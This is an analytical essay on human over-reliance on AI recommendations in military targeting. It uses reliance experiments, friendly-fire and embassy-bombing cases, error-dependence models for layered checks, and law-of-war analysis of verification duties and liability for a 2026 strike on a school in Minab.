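In a controlled experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI's recommendation. Adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change over-reliance or under-reliance.

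The reason is probably that a language model can write a persuasive case for a wrong conclusion, and the reader has nothing to check that case against. A source comes from outside the model and may contradict its answer. A dated satellite image would therefore be more useful to a targeting officer than a paragraph on why a building is probably a munitions store.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

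Seeing the software's label first may shape what a reviewer notices afterwards. One remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before the label appears. The cadet experiment did this, and even the public followed wrong advice in only about 18 percent of cases. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people could open the chat before they had an answer of their own, and they followed about 80 percent of the wrong answers they saw. The order may explain part of that gap, but the tasks were too different to tell how much.

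*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, reviews earlier experiments that tested delay more directly. Some hid the recommendation for a while, and others required people to make a provisional decision before seeing it. These methods can make people less likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it is right, so judging first can make them more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

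Whether judging first helps depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose it makes reviewers 10 percentage points less likely to follow the machine, both when the machine is right and when it is wrong. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, 1,000 recommendations include 900 good ones and 100 bad ones. The reviewers stop 10 more bad strikes and 90 more good ones. This is worthwhile if a bad strike does more than nine times as much harm as holding up a good one. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 99 times.

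The condition is usually easy to meet for a planned strike on a fixed building, because holding up a valid strike may mean a day's delay, while a mistaken strike may kill everyone in a school. It often isn't easy to meet for a missile battery with an object flying towards it, because failing to fire can get the crew killed. Having officers judge before they see the AI's recommendation therefore suits deliberate targeting much better than air defence. It also requires evidence that the machine hasn't already interpreted, so an officer who reads an AI-written summary before recording an opinion has hardly judged first, even if they haven't yet seen the recommendation.

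### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet had not sent the electronic reply that would have identified it as friendly. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

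The crews' training may have been part of the problem. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the training had focused on recognising generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had taught operators to trust the system's software. The board also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate made an accident likely.

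Automation bias describes the operators' training better than their decision to fire on the Tornado, though writers often cite these cases as textbook examples of it. The operators had about a minute, believed they were under attack and had no second source to consult. A crew whose trust in the system was perfectly calibrated might well have fired on the same evidence. The British inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, but waiting would have risked their own lives. The case does show that professional training can lead a crew to trust a system too much.

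### From the laboratory to a targeting team

None of these experiments reproduces a targeting team at work, and they differ most in what people could check.

| Study | Participants | Decision | Evidence of their own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues, 1999 | 80 students | Responding to flight events | Reliable gauges | Missed 41 percent of events the computer had missed |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Identifying aircraft | Visible features in the easier rounds | Followed wrong AI advice in 8 and 18 percent of cases |
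| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approving strikes | Details on the screen | Trusted AI less than human officers |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | People in simulated battle scenes | Whether to shoot | The scene itself | No significant effect |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people | Solving puzzles | Their own reasoning | Followed about 80 percent of wrong answers they consulted, in the first experiment |

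Professional procedure plausibly reduces the bias. Unlike a student using a chatbot, who works alone and loses little by being wrong, the analysts, planners, lawyers and commander who review a target have different jobs and may have to answer for the result. Several reviewers add less, though, if they all read the same faulty summary. Under doctrine, reviewers should also look for other sources, and many have years of practice. Experience seems to help, since in *Stuck on Suggestions* the pathology experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

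In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told at once whether they had been right. They overrode the chatbot 42.3 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 20.0 percent for the other participants, and followed it slightly more often when it was right. They had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which people don't seem to do when they simply make their own judgment before seeing the machine's. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

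Targeting staff have stronger motives than a 20-cent payment, but they rarely get such feedback. They can learn from damage assessment within hours that a building has collapsed. It may take months to establish that the building was a school, and the people who approved the strike may never find out. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't separate their effects. If feedback accounted for most of the effect, an experienced targeting officer may have approved targets for years with very little practice at recognising false ones.

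Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin warn that standing orders could also tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the fault would then lie with the organisation. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they doubt that officers using Lavender had only seconds to decide, and think the approvals reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. A former senior military official told Defense One that demand for more targets grows in every conflict as the prepared list runs out. An officer may therefore work quickly because a commander wants more targets, rather than because of bias.

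The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to real targeting teams. Experiments with students and puzzle-solvers probably overstate how often a trained analyst with a clear image would accept a false label. The chatbot experiments may be more accurate for a commander who reads a summary of a summary and has little evidence that could contradict it. Military training and procedure are most likely to reduce the bias among analysts who can still see the original evidence, most of whom work early in the process.

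## What a last check adds to earlier ones

Two checks in a row can catch far fewer errors than their separate success rates suggest, because the second helps only with errors that the first missed. The example below uses hypothetical numbers to show how large the difference can be.

Suppose staff propose 1,000 targets, and in 50 cases the building is not what the target folder describes. An early check catches 80 percent of these errors, which leaves 10. An independent late check that also catches 80 percent of the errors that reach it would catch 8 of those 10. But if the late reviewers rely on the same database as the early ones, they will tend to accept the same false entries. If they catch only 20 percent of the remaining errors, the late check prevents 2 bad strikes instead of 8.

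The general formula is:

**wrong targets struck = targets proposed × share that are wrong × share of errors the early check misses × share of those missed errors that the late check also misses**

With the shared database, this gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8. The last term is the late check's miss rate for errors that the early check also missed. Even without a shared database, this rate can be much higher than the late team's overall miss rate, because the early check has already removed the easy errors.

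### Common causes

Safety engineers call the use of several protective layers "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates the benefit in the optimistic case where the layers fail independently. If five safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, all five fail together only once in ten billion cases. This figure does not apply if one cause can defeat all five.

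Before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the target passed several checks that all depended on the same few facts. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, the CIA's director, Tenet (1999), said that an officer had a street address for the Yugoslav arms agency but no map that showed the building. The officer estimated its position with a land-navigation method that gives only approximate locations, and picked the wrong building. Three CIA meetings reviewed the nomination without asking about the method. Military reviewers then compared the coordinates with a database where an analyst had entered the same information, which Tenet called a "circular process". The collateral damage assessment found no sensitive sites nearby because every database still listed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away.

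The only doubt came from an intelligence officer outside the process, who had learned of the nomination by chance. He remembered that the arms agency was a block away from the nominated building, and phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. On the day of the strike he discovered that the building was on that night's list and phoned again, but the aircraft were already on their way. The people in Europe thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target. His memory was a better check than the formal reviews because it didn't come from the database, though even he never suspected that the building was an embassy.

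Most checks are neither fully independent nor fully dependent. Engineers who assess human error in nuclear plants have a formula for the cases in between, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write in a general form:

**chance that the second check fails after the first has failed = a + (1 − a) × k**

Here k is the second check's failure rate when it is independent of the first, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The standard method sets a at 5 percent for "low" dependence, 14.3 percent for "moderate" and 50 percent for "high". With k at 20 percent, the late check would let through 2.4, 3.1 or 6 of the 10 remaining errors, respectively. In the example it lets through 8, which corresponds to a dependence of 75 percent.

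Yang and Park point out that the method's creators chose these levels without a documented basis, and engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their own estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from 20 to 100 percent across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures, so using any of them for targeting would be unwise.

Software gives better measurements of how often separate checks fail together. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Across a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about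 115 expected if they had failed independently. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

That average combines very different results. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the others failed about 416 times each, slightly more often than a single program did. Voting removed the errors that only one program in a trio made, but not those that two of them shared. Likewise, a second reviewer of a target may be very good at catching a colleague's slip but unable to catch an error in an entry that both of them trust.

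A second AI system used as the late check may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Exam questions and grading differ greatly from satellite imagery, but the results suggest that giving the second system different evidence would help more than buying it from a different company.

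### Second checks by people

People's errors can be nearly independent when each person looks at the original evidence. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched blurry images, modelled on mammograms, for a rare letter. People working alone found 40 percent of the letters. Members of pairs who could not see each other's results did slightly better individually, finding 50 and 46 percent, and together they found 71 percent. If their misses had been fully independent, they would have found 73 percent together, so their misses were almost unrelated.

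These misses probably came mostly from haste or inattention, which vary from person to person, whereas a false database entry is the same for everyone who opens it. In another experiment, second inspectors could see marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner, and they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Pairs still did much better than people working alone.

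Hospitals offer a less encouraging example. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports on 298 nurses observed giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses carried out 36 of those checks independently, while in 3,296 cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double-checks had no significant association with fewer errors, but the study could have missed a moderate benefit because only 231 of the doses that required a double-check went without a complete one. Where double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse check the original order before looking at the first nurse's result. A targeting reviewer could similarly examine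 a recent image before opening the folder.

An extra check can also do harm if it makes earlier reviewers less careful. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* makes this argument about guards at nuclear sites, warning of "social shirking" as well as errors with a common cause. In the example, suppose the early analysts relax because they know someone will look again, and catch 70 percent of errors instead of 80. Fifteen errors then reach the late check. If the late reviewers use the same database, they stop 3 and let 12 through, more than the 10 that would have got through without a late check. In this case, the late check does net harm once early detection falls below 75 percent.

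In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that such arguments call for careful planning but don't show that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. The experiments support Bunn on this point, since Cymek found no sign that first inspectors tried less hard because a second inspector would follow.

### False alarms

Reviewers also object to some correct targets. Suppose that at each check they object to 5 percent of the correct targets they see. Of the 950 correct targets, about 902 pass the early check, and reviewers at the late check object to about 45 of those. If the late check is independent and its reviewers catch 8 incorrect targets, they raise about 53 objections, of which only 15 percent are right. With the shared database, they catch 2 incorrect targets, and only 4 percent of their objections are right.

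Early reviewers have the same false-alarm rate as late reviewers, but a larger share of their objections, 46 percent, are right because they see 50 wrong targets rather than 10. A better early check leaves fewer wrong targets for late reviewers to find, so a smaller share of their objections are right and the late check looks less credible.

As with better software, a commander who gets so many false alarms learns to discount objections, especially since each one delays a strike and overriding it nearly always seems to turn out well. Hospitals have a similar problem. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, only 10 to 20 percent of clinical alarms need any intervention, and staff come to assume that the next one doesn't matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians can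 override more than 90 percent of medication alerts, and that doing so becomes a habit. If most old entries carried a warning, the commanders who bypassed the warnings before Minab may have been in the same position.

False alarms don't always lead people to ignore warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often with warning systems that had different false-alarm rates. So it is hard to predict how quickly officers would start ignoring warnings.

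It is usually a mistake to override an objection because most objections are wrong. About 1.1 percent of the targets that reach the independent late check are wrong, compared with 15 percent of those that draw an objection and 0.2 percent of those that pass. The commander can have staff re-examine the 53 targets with objections instead of all 912, and they will find 8 of the 10 errors if the second look is good enough. If the late check uses the shared database, a pass lowers the chance of error only from 1.1 to 0.9 percent, so the commander learns almost nothing from an approval.

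Fewer false alarms would improve the late reviewers' credibility much more than better detection would. If the independent reviewers caught all 10 errors, 18 percent of their objections would be right. If they still caught 8 but wrongly objected to only 1 percent of correct targets, 47 percent would be right.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The example assumes that reviewers stay equally alert however few errors they see, which is probably too generous. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in Wolfe and colleagues' original experiment, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Errors are about as rare for the late reviewers as targets were in the second case. If the reviewers' miss rate rose in the same way, they would miss 3 of the 10 errors at work, even if their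 results in a training course with many planted errors had suggested they would miss fewer than one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were about as good at telling targets from other objects when targets were rare as when they were common, but much more inclined to answer that no target was there. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. The average shift toward that answer may be an overestimate, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

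Feedback after every decision made the shift larger. That complicates the hopeful result from the previous section, where payment and immediate feedback helped people resist a chatbot that was often wrong. But a reviewer who is told after almost every target that it was correct will learn to expect the next one to be correct too.

Inattention may also matter. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. All this research concerns finding an object in an image, which is a different task from judging whether a folder's description is out of date, but both tasks consist mostly of confirming that nothing is wrong.

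### What one successful catch proves

A late check that catches only 5 percent of errors still has a 1 in 20 chance of catching any given error. If a check has faced one error and caught it, that result therefore rules out only detection rates below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out rates below 80 percent at the same confidence, a force would need 14 catches in a row.

Even that calculation is possible only if somebody counts the misses. If people hear only about the errors that someone catches, as with the Chinese ship, they will see a perfect record whatever the true detection rate. In the example, the late reviewers who share a database stop 2 errors out of 10, but from their own files they would appear to have stopped 2 out of 2.

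John Hamre, then deputy defence secretary, told Congress that the Belgrade embassy bombing was, to his knowledge, the only strike of the campaign in which planners had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building (Hamre, 1999). That mistake was bound to come to light, because an embassy's government will complain within hours. If the same mistake had destroyed an ordinary office building, the United States might never have learned of it.

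People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from a narrow escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss, in which chance averted a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further studies, people who knew about near misses made riskier choices. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks, while those who saw it as one that almost happened took more precautions.

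### Which assumptions matter, and how to measure them

The table starts from the case with the shared database and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Errors the late check stops | Errors that get through | Late objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared database, as above | 2 | 8 | 4% |
| Late check catches 80% of what the early one missed | 8 | 2 | 15% |
| Early check catches 90% | 1 | 4 | 2% |
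| Early check catches 60% | 4 | 16 | 8% |
| 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong | 4 | 16 | 9% |
| Late check objects to 1% of correct targets | 2 | 8 | 18% |

The value of the late check depends most on its conditional detection rate, which is also the number outsiders know least about. The share of targets that are wrong changes how many people are in danger, but not the fraction of errors the late check removes. Raising the early check's detection rate from 80 to 90 percent halves the errors that get through. To achieve the same reduction, late reviewers would have to raise theirs from 20 to 60 percent. The false-alarm rate affects the result only through the commander, who lets all 10 errors through by overriding every objection.

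To replace these assumptions with measurements, a military would first have to find the errors it had missed. Auditors could take a random sample of approved targets and establish what each building is, using sources outside the target database. If they found no errors among 300 targets, they could rule out an error rate above about 1 percent. Damage assessments would also have to record what each building was used for.

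Staff would need to log every objection, including those commanders overrode, along with what later turned out to be true. They would also need to record which sources each reviewer had consulted. With enough cases, they could calculate what share of the errors missed by the early check were also missed by the late check, then use Yang and Park's formula to estimate how dependent the checks are on each other.

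Real errors are too rare to show how reliably late reviewers catch them. If reviewers caught 2 errors out of 10, their true detection rate could be from about 3 to 56 percent. Airports solve this problem by planting errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, tells screeners at once when they have found one, and tracks each screener's results. If reviewers found 20 planted errors out of 100, the range would narrow to between 13 and 29 percent.

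The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, planted targets improved people's detection of similar targets but helped little with different ones. The match matters even more for measurement, because planting obvious mistakes would overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. A realistic test would use entries that were once correct but are now out of date, and would add them before the early check so that late reviewers saw only those it had missed. Exercises would be the safest setting, because an uncaught planted error on a live target list could lead to a strike.

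## When the law of war requires verification

The law of war governs conduct and sets no acceptable error rate. A force can strike a school without breaking the rules on verification, but it breaks them if it skips its checks, even if every target turns out to be military. The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires forces to find out what a target is and, separately, to stop if the target turns out to be civilian.

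### The duties in order of time

The duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians applies throughout an operation, and *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, stresses that this includes planning as well as the moment of approval. The duty may not apply in peacetime, when most of the law of war doesn't. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 was therefore probably not bound by Article 57, but the planners who used the old entry in 2026 were.

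Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Article 52 defines this as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A description of a building that was true in 2013 therefore doesn't establish whether the building is a military objective in 2026.

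In *Target Selection by Machines* (Articles of War, 2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides the object's legal status, and confirms that the object being targeted is the one described. Sari writes that someone can know rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. Legal classification was easy at Minab because a naval building is a lawful target. As far as outsiders can tell, the force went wrong in assessing the reliability of its information.

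Planners must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, including the timing of an attack. Timing can protect people even when the target folder is wrong, since the school would probably have been empty if the missile had hit at night. But planners tend to change the timing only if they expect civilians nearby. The ban on attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm has the same weakness, because a planner who mistakes a school for a naval building expects few civilian deaths there.

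The last duty is to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". The wording doesn't specify a rank or office, so the duty covers the crew as well as the commander. It is narrower than the duty to verify because it applies only once somebody can see an error, whereas the duty to verify requires people to look for errors.

### When the target's status is in doubt

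Article 52 also requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school, is not in military use. A similar rule treats people as civilians in case of doubt. Britain applies the presumption only where the doubt is "substantial", according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts.

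They also point out that the treaty's presumption applies only when someone has doubts, so it gives the least protection when a false description looks most convincing. An officer who reads "naval building" has no reason to consider whether it is a school. A warning that the entry is years old could raise doubt, but a government lawyer might reply that the officer's doubt was about the age of the data, not about how a building known to be civilian was being used. The duty to verify avoids this argument because it applies whether or not anyone has doubts.

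### What binds the United States

Nasu and Watts count 177 states that have ratified the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they are still bound by customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as legally required. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, writes that the United States does not dispute that the rule on precautions is customary law. Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, considers in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the main rules on targeting and precautions bind all three countries. Nasu and Watts, however, call the customary status of the presumption unsettled.

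The Pentagon's position has moved towards the treaty. Its *Law of War Manual* of 2015 said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Before the 2023 revision, a Just Security article criticized the manual for not discussing the rule on verifying targets. The revision adds a section on verification and says commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

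Nasu and Watts object that the new presumption goes further than the treaty because it doesn't depend on doubt, and they worry that soldiers will hesitate in combat. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, found the changes significant but confusing to implement. For planned strikes, the section on verification is probably the more useful change. According to Sari, the first precaution it lists is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target. An American commander therefore can't claim that the manual allowed him to accept a database entry without reviewing it.

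### "Feasible" and the reasonable commander

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, given the time, information and technical means available, so there is no fixed list of feasible precautions. Comparing satellite images may be feasible for a building that has stood in the same place for decades, but not for a launcher that is about to fire.

Better tools can make the duty more demanding. Another article in Articles of War's series on the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining data. If software can compare two images in seconds, a force that has the software will find it harder to justify not using it.

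In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that once fast, AI-driven operations become normal, people will judge what is reasonable by that pace and excuse the errors it causes as accidents. This could well happen, since military lawyers judge commanders partly by what other commanders do, but it would be a poor reading of the law. Military needs such as surprise count in deciding what is feasible, but a force that chose its own timetable can't treat that timetable as imposed by the enemy. Boothby makes a related point about Minab, where a long build-up before the first day gave planners every opportunity to choose their targets with great care.

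Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable person in the same position would have believed with the information available at the time. According to Sari, the appeal judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, stated the test this way. The rule protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. On its own, it would also reward officers for not seeking information, because they would be judged only on the little they had. Boothby therefore pairs it with a second rule, that attackers must obtain as much relevant information as possible beforehand.

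The meaning of "available" is uncertain inside a large organisation. The 2019 note on the school was available to the US military, but apparently not to the officers who built the strike list. It would be unfair to hold an officer responsible for missing a note in a system he couldn't search, but the organisation has a weaker excuse. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information on targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites this passage to argue that the duty to verify covers the whole process that leads to a strike.

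### Relying on an entry that may be stale

Commanders may rely on intelligence that others produced, and at long range they have little choice, but they remain responsible for assessing whether it is reliable. If they have reason to think an entry is out of date, they can have it checked, postpone the strike, or go ahead because no further check is feasible.

Attacking on the basis of an old report can be lawful. A reasonable commander might do so if the report is the only evidence about a launcher that may be about to fire on a city. The same decision is very hard to defend when the target is a fixed building that will still be there next week. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile the duty to do "everything feasible" with the use of years-old data when unclassified satellite images showed the change. CNN's sources said the warnings before Minab were bypassed for "expediency," but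 that would not excuse skipping a check, since a check can be inconvenient and still feasible.

The duty to verify applies to each target, so a low risk of error per target doesn't remove it. The best defence is that the warnings were general and that most old entries are probably still right. Suppose each of 100 unreviewed entries has a 2 percent chance of describing a civilian building as military (an invented figure), and that the errors are independent. Any one entry is probably correct, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is wrong is 87 percent. That makes it harder to call a strike on a wrongly listed building an unforeseeable accident.

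Woodcock and Dorsey report the account of a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who says in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He says that analysts routinely warned their seniors about records that had gone years without review, and that the leadership accepted this. This is one man's account, but if it is accurate, the agency knew that its entries were going out of date and broke its own rule.

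The same test applies to what an AI system produces. In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Natali Gbele argues that commanders must assess the reliability of the system as well as the target information. The researcher Marta Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She says that such platforms can flag how recent their data is, and that failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. That seems right if staff could have turned on such a function and did not. But a commander who saw only a fluent summary with no dates may have had no reason to doubt it, and in that case the fault lies mainly with whoever designed or approved the display.

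### Why the duty can't wait until the end

The legal case for verifying planned strikes early begins with Article 57, which places the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack. They do most of that work long before launch. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, adds that some precautions are feasible only for senior commanders and only in advance. A four-star commander can order new satellite coverage of a whole province, for instance, but a lieutenant can't. Senior officers who leave verification to the last person in the chain therefore leave it to someone who can do much less. (Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which has called for a war-crimes investigation.)

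A force that skips early verification but promises to stop if anything looks wrong keeps only the duty to cancel an attack, which is weaker than the duty to verify the target. The duty to cancel does not make up for the missing verification, because a false description of the target may give the people at the end of the process nothing to notice.

A building correctly approved as a target on Monday may hold refugees by Friday, so verification has to continue after a target passes its review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, holds that attackers must keep gathering and analysing information up to launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It also holds that attackers can't classify an object as military once and for all, but must keep validating that classification.

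These positions are compatible when a person has chosen the building to strike. The force must establish what the building is before approving the strike, then watch for changes. The positions conflict for weapons that choose their own targets. The ICRC wants people to make every legal assessment before they activate such a weapon. Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying a target that the weapon has not yet found, so the machine must do part of the verification. His argument is strong for autonomous weapons, but it does not support late verification in AI-assisted targeting, where a person knows which building the missile will hit before launch.

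The duty to cancel also raises questions about Minab. Just Security describes three missiles striking in quick succession and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. Nobody could have done so if the force had programmed the missiles to arrive within moments of each other. Boothby wants investigators to find out whether the weapon carried a camera and, if so, whether the pictures showed signs of a school. A controller who saw a playground in time to divert the missile would have had to do so. If the controller had no picture, there would have been no breach of the duty to cancel, but the planners might have to explain why they didn't use a camera if one was available.

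### Was the Minab strike unlawful?

Lawyers disagree most about the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks directed at civilians or civilian objects. Just Security treats it as an objective rule, so a strike aimed at a building that was in fact a school violates it on its face. Boothby also says the attack appears to have violated it. Rona doubts that it did, assuming the attackers honestly believed the building was part of the base. According to Just Security, the American view is that a reasonable, good-faith belief about the target is enough.

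Despite this disagreement, both approaches require an assessment of precautions, and the analyses are much closer on that question. The American view requires the belief to be reasonable, which depends largely on how well the force checked. Rona thinks a breach is almost certain. According to Kumar, more than 100 American experts in international law said in a joint statement on 2 April that the strike probably violated the law of war.

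Gbele cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who argues that if journalists could identify the school from open sources, military staff could have done so too. The journalists had an easier task because they knew which building to look up, while the planners had a long list and no reason to single this one out. But the planners had months, and checking the whole list would not have taken much work. If a search of maps, business listings and recent images took ten minutes for each fixed target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. Such a search would miss some civilian buildings, but by every published account the school was easy to find.

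Nasu and Watts warned in 2023 that critics too readily infer from civilian deaths, or from an error, that a force neglected its precautions. They are right, and the number of dead at Minab does not establish what the planners did. The stronger evidence is the reported failure to take an ordinary step that would probably have worked. Even that evidence is provisional while the Pentagon withholds its investigation. A record showing that analysts had examined recent images and found specific signs of military use would change the assessment considerably, though nobody has suggested that one exists. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is badly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack that kills civilians. One reason is that the answers depend on what decision-makers knew, and their government controls the record.

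Iran had duties too. Article 58 requires states to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible, and Boothby sees a clear breach in putting a school beside a military compound. That is a serious point about Iran's responsibility to the children, but under Article 51 of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions.

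### Mistake, negligence and war crime

Whether a breach of the law of war is also a war crime depends mostly on what the people responsible knew and intended.

| State of mind | How it might look at Minab | Breach of precautions? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | Staff checked recent sources, which all pointed to a naval building | No | No |
| Negligence | Staff should have checked recent sources and did not | Yes | Generally not |
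| Recklessness | A commander knew of a serious risk of hitting civilian buildings and accepted it without good reason | Yes | Disputed |
| Intent | A commander knew that the building was only a school and ordered the strike | Yes | Yes |

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct attacks "intentionally" at civilian objects. According to Rona, who worked on the definitions of the crimes for the ICRC, the drafters left out failure to take precautions because they thought the standard was too vague to punish as a crime. Just Security concludes that an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of intent.

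Kumar bases her case for liability on recklessness. She cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 Galić judgment, which held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and an ICRC study that takes the same view. She acknowledges that experts disagree and that American military law generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said it typically reserved the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, discuss responsibility for recklessness under the heading of legal reform, which suggests that the existing law is at least unclear.

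Bo argues that a gross failure to verify can serve as evidence of intent or recklessness. At Minab, she says, the failure was so plain that it would be difficult to deny that the targeting staff either meant to attack civilians or consciously accepted the risk. The evidence doesn't support an intent to attack civilians, because the published accounts fit an oversight shared among several offices much better than a wish to hit a school. Conscious acceptance of risk is more plausible, particularly for the commanders who reportedly set warnings aside. Bo, Rona, Boothby and Kumar all wrote before CNN reported those warnings in July. A prosecutor would still have to prove what the warnings contained and how much risk the commanders understood from them.

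Rona believes American law offers another route. The US War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, and he thinks a school can fit that description. This reading is strained, because another article of the same 1907 regulations lists education separately from those purposes, so its absence from the rule on bombardment may well have been deliberate. Just Security reads the Act as requiring intentional harm.

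### Who answers for an error spread over many people

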